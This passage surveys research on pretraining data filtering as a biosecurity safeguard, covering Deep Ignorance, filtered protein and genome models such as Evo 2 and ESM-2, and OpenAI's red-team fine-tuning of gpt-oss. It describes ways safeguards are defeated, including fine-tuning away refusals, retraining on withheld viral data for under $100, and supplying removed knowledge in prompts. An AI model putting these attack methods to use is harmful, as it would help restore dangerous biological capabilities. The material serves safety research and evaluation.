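The effect of filtering on legitimate biology is less clear. The team's separate biology score covered high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. RMU did some of its worst damage in virology. The list removes many documents with technical virology terms, so a vaccine researcher might find a filtered model no better than an unlearned one.

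### Teaching the knowledge back

Filtering did best against fine-tuning attacks, which had been unlearning's greatest weakness. The researchers fine-tuned their models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the exam questions came from those papers. No attack in the ten earlier studies used for comparison ran for more than 3,000 steps.

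The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that a developer adds after pretraining. Circuit breaking is similar to RMU and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original, which scrambles the model's processing of the text. A second version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to bring out hidden knowledge and train against it. The researchers left out TAR, the tamper-resistance method from the previous section, because they considered it expensive and delicate.

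Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking led to slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering led to slightly lower scores on the separately rated answers. During fine-tuning, the models with circuit breaking soon returned to about the level of the unfiltered model, but the filtered models were still below that level at the end. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text was enough to disable circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all.

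The filtered models did learn from the papers, and their scores rose. O'Brien and colleagues count a model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered baseline after this training, so a model could recover a good deal of knowledge and still qualify. Stephen Casper, the study's other lead author, claimed more than the experiments support when he said in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

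O'Brien and colleagues are more modest in the paper, conceding that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. The whole attack took 17 hours on two chips. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training data. They guess, based on WMDP's cost of more than $200,000, that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. This guess is very rough, because the WMDP money also paid for writing and checking thousands of exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, while truly dangerous material could be harder to collect than published papers on related subjects. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which an attack's success depended heavily on the contents of the fine-tuning data. But researchers still know little about how the effort of assembling truly dangerous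 data relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

### What filtering did not stop

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers to test how well filtered models could use an answer supplied in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as high as the unfiltered model when given them. The researchers compare the test to a search tool that always finds the right passage, so the results probably overstate how well a filtered model would do with a real search engine.

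Circuit breaking worked much better here, because it interferes whenever the model processes the subject, wherever the information came from. Models with both safeguards did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. They also resisted attacks better than models with only one safeguard when the researchers gave them example questions and answers or interfered with their activations.

But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts in the prompt. Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Circuit breaking can, but fine-tuning undoes it. This is the paper's most serious result for open-weight models, since an attacker can both fine-tune the model and supply the missing information.

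The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, one with errors a layperson wouldn't notice and one altered so heavily that it was nearly nonsense, and mixed these documents into the annealing data. They expected this to strengthen the filter because Anthropic had reported success with a similar idea on a smaller scale. It slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice questions, but it often raised scores in other tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the falsehoods didn't form a consistent set of beliefs.

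Filtering seems to be the wrong tool for some other problems. Maini and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text without toxic and harmful content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked those models and found them only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and easier to push into it with examples in the prompt. They suggest that this is because such behaviour depends on a model's propensities rather than its knowledge. A model needs precise facts to answer a virology question, and those facts come from a small share of documents. It needs no particular knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request.

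*Open Technical Problems*, the later paper by Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, describes a narrower range of cases in which filtering works. The paper, which appeared in a journal in March 2026, sets out 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. It reports that filtering has given durable protection when researchers removed whole fields of science or engineering, but not when they removed niche scientific topics. Casper and colleagues do not know whether filtering can separate subjects as closely linked as attacking and defending computer systems. They also suggest that larger models may need more thorough filters because they learn more from each example. A developer might only discover that a filter had failed at the end of a long training run.

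### Could a capable model work out what was removed?

People first worked out dangerous biology from more general science, and a model that keeps the general science and reasons well enough could in principle do the same. The developer could then prevent this only by removing the general science too or by making the model worse at reasoning, and either would make the model less useful to legitimate users. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that had passed a filter. They cite research in which language models pieced together general knowledge from information scattered across their training data.

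Whether a model can deduce the knowledge that was filtered out probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Some of it follows from principles. But a lot of biology consists of results that nobody could have predicted with confidence, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. A model would have to guess these, look them up or run the experiment.

*Deep Ignorance* provides little evidence on whether models can rederive knowledge filtered from their training data. Its filtered models didn't rederive the missing biology, but they were small, trained on relatively little text, and answered questions without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might do better.

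The closest test so far is Marosi and Antal's *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (November 2026). The two researchers, at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, withheld harmless skills from models of up to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained small models on chess games in which nobody gives check (a threat to the king that the player must deal with immediately). They then showed the models the first check of a new game. Among the legal replies, the filtered models' top choice matched the player's actual move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. The filtered models had learned almost everything about choosing between replies to a check from positions without one.

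The models were much worse at recognizing that a check required a reply. In a related experiment, a model was trained on games containing checks, but not on predicting the replies. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. When the researchers restored the missing training, a third of the probability moved away from those moves within the first million tokens, 0.9% of the tokens a new model would need to learn the skill.

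A model with a low score can therefore be close to having a skill. The researchers found an even more striking case with text that describes molecules, in which a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never been trained to predict those digits gave the right one a probability of 0.04%. Once the training signal returned, two updates raised that probability to 36%. This is a problem for anyone who relies on WMDP scores near chance, because a model with such a score could need very little data to catch up.

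Marosi and Antal also found a simple rule for what happens when a filter lets some examples through. If *f* is the share of examples that remains, then for two models that have made equal progress on everything else:

odds with filter = *f* × odds with full training + (1 − *f*) × odds with no training on the skill

For example, if full training gives a model odds of 9 to 1 in favour of making a legal move in a given chess position (90%), and no training on the skill gives it even odds (50%), a filter that misses 10% of the examples would leave odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 (about 64%). A perfect filter would still leave a probability of 50%, because of what the model learns elsewhere. The rule predicted the results well for chess and, in a 7-billion-parameter model, for the capitals of countries. Other skills followed the same pattern only after the researchers adjusted the formula to fit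 them.

### Filtering at larger scales

O'Brien and colleagues called for studies of how filtering works as models grow, and O'Brien has said that EleutherAI wanted to run one but lacked the computing power. Two such studies have now appeared, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of different sizes and found that filtering became more effective with scale. For their largest, 1.8-billion-parameter models, filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. Yet hostile fine-tuning could restore the knowledge using less than 0.2% of the number of tokens used in pretraining, and larger models needed a smaller percentage.

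Marosi and Antal's results explain how both can be true. As a model improves, the rest of its training gives it a shrinking share of the skill it would gain from direct training, so a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one. But the same general progress makes the missing skill easier to learn once the data return. They restored the lesson about capital cities at different points in the training of two 7-billion-parameter models. At the three earliest points, neither model reached the target score. At the last three, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that a new model would need, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%.

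Their experiment with Rust, a programming language, is more like *Deep Ignorance*, because it removed whole documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual amount of Rust wrote code that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After more training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of its original training, it reached 37%, while the unfiltered model was at 41%.

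By these standards, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* was short, using 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the number used in pretraining. The filtered models might have caught up if the attack had continued, though that would have required more text on the subject or more passes over the same papers.

Marosi and Antal's new work supports the case for filtering over unlearning. They compared chess models that had never learned to answer a check with models that had learned and then lost the skill, some of them through a version of RMU. The models that had never learned it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the same level. When only a tenth of the examples were restored, they reached that level in 5 of 13 cases, compared with 51 of 52 for the models that had lost the skill.

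The rederivation objection is partly right. A filtered model can learn much of a missing skill from the rest of its training data, and a better model will need less help to learn what remains. But the filtered models stayed behind the unfiltered ones, and the gap grew as they improved. Neither study tested weapons-related biology or let models reason before answering, and their largest models were about the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, far smaller than the leading open models.

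### O'Brien's change of mind

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that the paper had been too optimistic about data filtering. Its results hadn't changed, but O'Brien regretted that it had set out to show what filtering could do instead of stressing that filtering isn't enough for models that anyone can download. An attacker can still fine-tune such a model on the missing material or include that material in the prompt.

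The original Deep Ignorance paper described both weaknesses. But O'Brien and colleagues also argued in a footnote that they weren't too worrying, because an attacker with a search tool gains little from the model. O'Brien took a similar view of fine-tuning in the summer of 2025, since someone who already had the right documents to train a model on didn't seem to gain much from it.

O'Brien now thinks this relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time. A chatbot that mainly supplies information is of little use to someone who already has it, but coding agents also do the work. O'Brien knows how to program, but by autumn 2026 was getting enormous help from a group of Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker with a folder of relevant papers might gain a lot from a model that can read them, plan with them and fix what goes wrong.

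This argument rests on one researcher's experience with software, and biology also takes laboratory work that a language model can't do by itself. But no experiment supported the footnote's reassurance either. Until someone tests it, it seems unwise to assume that a filtered model given the right papers would be harmless.

O'Brien still expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, but worries that companies will treat it as a complete solution. O'Brien gave the Chinese developer Moonshot as a possible example, which another researcher disputed. O'Brien thinks open models need safeguards that stop them from both learning dangerous material and reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt, and that survive fine-tuning. More computing power won't produce these safeguards without better science. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents of ten open model families and found no mention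 of training to resist tampering.

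## Filtered protein and genome models

Developers have also tried to keep dangerous biology out of models that learn from gene and protein sequences instead of prose. A few had left viruses out of their training data before O'Brien and colleagues published their experiments on filtering text. Filtering is easier to study in these models because public databases record which organism each sequence comes from.

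### Learning from sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and DNA is a string of four kinds of nucleotide. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so a model can learn from them much as it does from text. During training, a protein language model such as ESM-2 predicts hidden amino acids, and a genome language model such as Evo 2 predicts the next nucleotide.

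Nobody tells the model what any gene does. But evolution weeds out many sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts natural sequences well has learned something about which ones do. Researchers can use this to judge a mutation:

mutation score = log(probability of the new amino acid) − log(probability of the original one)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the new one 2%, the score is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.40), or about −3, and the mutation probably damages the protein. Someone could use predictions like this about a virus to design a vaccine or to make the virus more dangerous.

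Most of these models are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. Universities built the vast majority. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits the field more than a shortage of computing power.

Sources differ on how many of these models are open-weight. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes specialised biological models as typically open-weight, but Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of the models in its database. Developers rarely restrict the rest to a paid service, and nearly half of all the models come with their training data. Only 1.4% of the models have any safeguards, excluding the leading general-purpose language models. About a third of the biology-specific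 models with safeguards were trained on filtered data.

### Why Evo 2 has not seen human viruses

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with Stanford University, the chip company Nvidia and others. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single nucleotide, from across the tree of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

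The developers said they did this because they were releasing the weights and wanted to be sure the model did not spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of them, told The New York Times (2026). Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the precaution commendable, since developers get no guidance on what they should do.

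The Evo team had already excluded these viruses from its first model. After that release, experts wrote about the remaining risks, and Brixi and colleagues state that they worked with those experts on the exclusion in Evo 2. This is unusually direct evidence that outsiders were involved in a developer's decision, although the team seems to have relied on the experts' judgement rather than on a published filtering method. The Evo 2 preprint came out in February 2025, six months before *Deep Ignorance*, so that paper can't have prompted the exclusion.

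The exclusion appeared to work. Evo 2's scores for mutations in human viral proteins showed no correlation with laboratory measurements, and when the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. The team warns in the preprint that further training might get around the exclusion.

Arc researchers later gave Evo extra training on a well-studied bacteriophage and its relatives, then made DNA from 285 of its designs, The New York Times reported in August 2026. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses, all harmless to humans and close to natural ones. The experiment didn't test the filter, which had never covered bacteriophages. But it showed that a genome model can help design a working virus, which gives some idea of what the filter might be preventing.

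### The ESM-2 experiments

Nobody trained an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so it is impossible to know how much its poor performance on viruses comes from the filter. The UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others avoided this problem by training their own models with and without viral data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) used the design of ESM-2, the most common starting point for the fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's database.

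They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 49.5 million protein sequences. The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. The next two removed proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote (0.26%) and from all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.8%. At the largest size, the team had the resources to train only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

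The models had to fill in hidden amino acids, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. For the last task, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the models' internal computations.

On the first task, filtering hurt the models' predictions for viral proteins but barely changed those for other proteins. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the average error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats (natural-logarithm units), which means the filtered model typically gave the right amino acid a probability about 15% lower than the unfiltered model did. The narrowest filter removed about 1/42 as many sequences but still raised the error by 0.102 nats. The error on non-viral proteins never changed by more than 0.008 nats, a change of less than 1% in probability.

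The damage from filtering grew with model size. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations matched the laboratory's, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. On viral proteins, this correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when the filter had removed all viruses. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. At the largest size, the same filter also lowered accuracy at finding contacts in viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly raised it for other proteins. Rathi and Radford also found that the damage grew with model size when they filtered medical text.

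The filter mainly affected predictions about viruses that infect humans, but most of the affected proteins came from viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, which the unfiltered models handled best. In the largest model without viral data, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss on the first task, counting only families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. Mutation predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses compared with other protein models, which limits how much ability a filter can remove.

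### What it cost to undo the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. Average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models at every size, both at filling in amino acids and at predicting mutations. The most expensive case, the first task at the largest size, took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, an exaFLOP being 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 × 10¹² operations a second, and the researchers assumed that training would achieve 34% of that speed:

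24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds, or about 20 hours

At $4 an hour, that comes to $79. The lower estimate is $47.

Recovery did little harm to the models' other abilities, and the repaired model had no obvious lasting weakness. After the researchers trained it further on laboratory results, its correlation on viral proteins was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's.

The compute required rose with model size, from between 4.1 and 4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Five model sizes, each trained once, are weak evidence for this. The largest model needs 4.1 times as much compute per token as the next largest, which could explain the whole increase between them. If so, the compute required would keep rising with size, but so would the compute needed to do anything else with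 the model.

Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on permitted data, laboratory results for non-viral proteins, partly undid the filter's effect, raising the model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap of 0.091 remained between the two. A biologist adapting a filtered model for harmless work might therefore weaken the safeguard unintentionally.

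### Two tests of Evo 2's filter

A year earlier, Wei, Che and colleagues from Scale AI, Princeton University, the Center for AI Safety and other organisations had tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), they measured how well the model predicted the genomes of human viruses, the effects of mutations and the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

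On the first measure, fine-tuning on related viruses improved the model's predictions for a species it had not been trained on. After less than an hour of computing on one chip, those predictions were as good as the model's predictions for harmless sequences from its original training data. The improvement did not carry over well to more distant relatives. When the researchers withheld a whole genus, the level above species, longer training helped only modestly in one virus family and not significantly in another.

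On mutations, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 chip-hours, close to the score of an ESM-2 model that had trained on viruses. That is a large, cheap improvement, but 0.164 is still a weak correlation. Wei, Siegel and Henderson call the predictions too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised in their blog post *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

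The same post overstates the evidence when it says that some of the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". This claim rests on linear probes, which the researchers fitted using some laboratory results. Without any fine-tuning, a probe on Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.159 for mutations and, on a different measure of correlation, 0.46 for virulence. But Wei and colleagues also probed a Llama chatbot that had not trained on genetic sequences. They report that Evo 2 did 53% and 77% better, which puts the chatbot at about 0.10 and 0.26. Much of the probes' success must therefore have come from the laboratory results used to fit them, or from simple patterns that any large model picks up. Evo 2's advantage may come from general rules of biology that also hold for viruses. The virulence test covered only influenza, with 369 examples.

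Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, got weaker results from the same version of Evo 2. Two of them, Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, also co-wrote the Evo 2 preprint. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. With four nucleotides, guessing gives 4. The released model scored 3.83 on human viruses held out from the fine-tuning, little better than guessing. Fine-tuning on other human viruses lowered this to 3.55 and fine-tuning on harmless bacteriophages lowered it to 3.73, a difference that was not statistically significant.

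In another test, the fine-tuned model had to predict a worrying property of a virus it had never seen. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialised tool. The filter's effect was not permanent, but someone interested in that property would have done better with the specialised tool.

### Would a filter last longer in a language model?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered language models on about 300 million tokens of the removed subject without fully restoring the models' knowledge of it. This makes filtering look much more durable in language models than in protein and genome models, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the attack needed only about $50 of computing, and that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filter for less than $100.

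| | Largest protein model | *Deep Ignorance* language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 315 billion | 550 billion |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Estimated computing cost | $47 to $79 | about $50 |
| Test | Filling in hidden amino acids | Answering exam questions |
| Result | Level with the unfiltered model | Still below the unfiltered model |

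The protein model went through more fine-tuning than the language model did, so part of the apparent difference in durability may only reflect the shorter attack on the language model. The token counts are not strictly comparable, since a token is a single amino acid in the protein model and a word or part of a word in the language model. The estimate of under $100 for the language model is also uncertain, because nobody continued that attack until the model caught up.

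The better reason to expect a language-model filter to last longer is that its data is harder to replace. Most of the viral sequences are public, labelled by species, and in the format the model learns from, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding them out of their estimate. Text about weapons is scattered across papers and websites, and someone has to judge what is relevant and correct. That work could cost far more than the computing, although O'Brien and colleagues' figure of tens of thousands of dollars was only a guess.

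The tests differ too. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their models to fill in viral amino acids and then mostly tested them on the same task, whereas the language model trained on scientific papers and then had to answer exam questions, which is a bigger step. To compare the two fairly, researchers could measure how soon the filtered language model matches the unfiltered one at predicting the words of unseen papers on the subject. It might do so long before its exam scores recover. Neither kind of test shows whether a model would help someone cause harm.

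The effect of model size on durability is also uncertain. In the protein models, the share of the original training tokens needed for recovery grew with size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank as language models got larger. The leading open language models are far larger than any model in these experiments.

Lack of skill may be another barrier, since some people who could afford the computing don't know how to fine-tune a model. That barrier is probably getting lower. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language models helping people remove safeguards from open biological models, and concludes that data filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

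Maiwald and colleagues think developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They found that a protein model mostly needed sequences from a particular virus family to perform well on that family, which is encouraging for data controls. Genome models also seem to depend heavily on their data. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 of them on viral tasks in *ViroBench* and concluded that the variety of species in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. Data restrictions would work best for data that scientists have not yet published. They would do little about the viral sequences already in public databases, or about the eight tested models that had already been trained on a wide range of viruses.

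## OpenAI's filtered data in GPT-4o and gpt-oss

The researchers who filtered the training data of protein models could measure the effect of filtering because they also trained copies on unfiltered data. Companies that sell chatbots publish much less, but OpenAI has reported removing weapons-related text from the pretraining data of two generations of models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss, the second of which anyone can download.

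### A filter older than the outside research

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI had earlier filtered GPT-4's pretraining data for a different purpose, to reduce the amount of inappropriate erotic text. The company shaped the model's behaviour mainly after pretraining, by rewarding the kinds of answers people preferred.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, describes the model's data and safety testing. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data using its Moderation API, which sorts text into categories of harm, and other safety classifiers. It aimed to remove CBRN material, along with violence, hateful content and child sexual abuse material.

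In the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI called filtering pretraining data "an additional layer of defense". It said most of its effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on nuance and context.

Public evidence suggests that OpenAI built its filter before the best-known outside research on the subject existed, so that research probably didn't influence it. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023. Li and colleagues published WMDP and RMU only a few months before the model's launch, and RMU would have been little help in designing a data filter. O'Brien and colleagues submitted *Deep Ignorance* on 8 August 2025, exactly a year after OpenAI's GPT-4o system card.

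### What OpenAI did to the data for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. The larger of its two models, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. The smaller has 21 billion parameters. OpenAI trained both on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge.

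OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered the models' training text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. It cites only the GPT-4o card as a source for the filters.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published on the same day, reports that the company also downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two.

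Unlike a filter, downsampling removes data from the whole dataset, whether or not it is dangerous. A fact that appears in ten papers will probably still appear in some of those left after the dataset is halved, so halving seems unlikely to keep a model from learning facts that many people have written about.

The introduction to what appears to be the first version of OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* doesn't cite *Deep Ignorance*. A later version cites it in a list of works about attackers who fine-tune open models. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew of the study by then, but they cited it for the attacks and not for the filtering.

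### Playing the attacker

OpenAI assumed that people would tamper with gpt-oss after its release and that it couldn't stop them. So before the release, its researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could through what they called malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. Then they made one version for biology and one for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version further to use a web browser and to answer expert-written and public biology questions.

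The public questions included WMDP's biology and chemistry sets. OpenAI used them to help train a more capable attacker. This was a form of uptake, though probably not one that Li and colleagues intended. Training on the questions also meant that WMDP could no longer serve as a fair test of the finished model.

OpenAI's researchers compared the results with o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models, and with three Chinese open models. They used four main biology tests:

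- Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on things that people usually learn from colleagues or in the laboratory.
- Long-form questions: written answers about the process of creating a biological threat, which another model grades.
- ProtocolQA: finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure.
- TroubleshootingBench: the same kind of task, with procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that aren't online.

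The table gives scores in per cent. The Chinese models had no browser and no extra training.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browser added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Same, with extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
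| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

OpenAI used the expert figures for comparison, and most of them represent strong experts rather than average ones. For tacit knowledge, the company also gave a higher figure of 80% for the experts' consensus, which no model reached.

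The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, but it scored 62.5% once the refusals were removed. The extra biology training added less than five points to any score, so most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

Even the strongest version of gpt-oss was well behind o3 at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The two scored almost the same on the long-form questions. They were also about a point apart on tacit knowledge, and OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which model scored higher.

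SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity version hardly improved. It scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and none of the models could break into a simulated network unaided. The researchers explained that gpt-oss had not been refusing these tasks to begin with and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. These results provide little evidence about the CBRN filter, which targeted other subjects.

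### From the scores to the release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was below High too.

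OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models in general more dangerous. On most tests, at least one of three existing open models (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2) scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI then found in its own follow-up tests that Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during the evaluation, were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and this strengthened the case for release.

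Both arguments are reasonable but have weaknesses. The first depends on o3 being below High, and by July 2025 OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as a High model in biology. The second could justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last. OpenAI's researchers saw this problem and warned that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

Neither argument depends on the filter, since the scores and the case for release would be the same if it had removed nothing. But if it did remove something important, the worst-case test has a gap. The obvious way to attack a filtered model is to train it on the missing material, which OpenAI's researchers never did. They listed this omission among the study's limitations and acknowledged that training on the filtered documents might have made the model more capable than their own fine-tuning did.

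A study of the worst case should probably have included training on the documents OpenAI removed, even though an attacker would need to assemble a replacement collection, which could be difficult. OpenAI had the documents and wouldn't have needed to release the resulting model.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to look at its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They saw an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with its authors. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

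METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The table shows five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed.

Some of the changes were substantial. METR was especially interested in ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using before it added TroubleshootingBench. ProtocolQA was therefore the main test evidence that o3 hadn't yet reached High capability. METR recommended training gpt-oss on more material like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI built a set of laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. Even after training on these, gpt-oss scored only 28.2% on ProtocolQA, far below the experts' 54%. The extra training makes this result more convincing than it would have been in the first draft.

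METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close gpt-oss or o3 came to the High threshold, although they can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

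The review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to recommendations that could be carried out within 14 business days, mostly about drawing out dangerous abilities and testing for them. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change. None of the recommendations METR and OpenAI describe publicly concerns the pretraining filter.

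### Did the filter do anything?

The gpt-oss model card describes the filter as a safety measure but does not quantify its effect. O'Brien and colleagues cited gpt-oss as an example of this omission when they announced *Deep Ignorance*.

There is no obvious sign that OpenAI's biosecurity filter lowered scores in virology, although one would expect it to affect those scores in particular. In a test of 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the human average of 40%. However, the models had a browser, with known sources of answers blocked, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filtered model can make good use of information it is given. A high score on this test therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was in the weights.

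The scores without a browser are more useful for judging the filter. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss scored 62.5% on the long-form questions, about three times the expert score. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring the knowledge a filter is meant to remove. The model clearly had knowledge of the subject despite the filtering.

But 62.5% was also lower than any of the three Chinese models scored on those questions, while gpt-oss beat all three on TroubleshootingBench. A model that reasons well but has lost some specific knowledge might produce this pattern, but so might one that knows fewer facts about everything. gpt-oss does seem weak on facts. OpenAI reported that it got 16.8% right on a test of short factual questions, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. The filter could explain the lower score on the long-form questions, but there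 is no particular reason to think it does.

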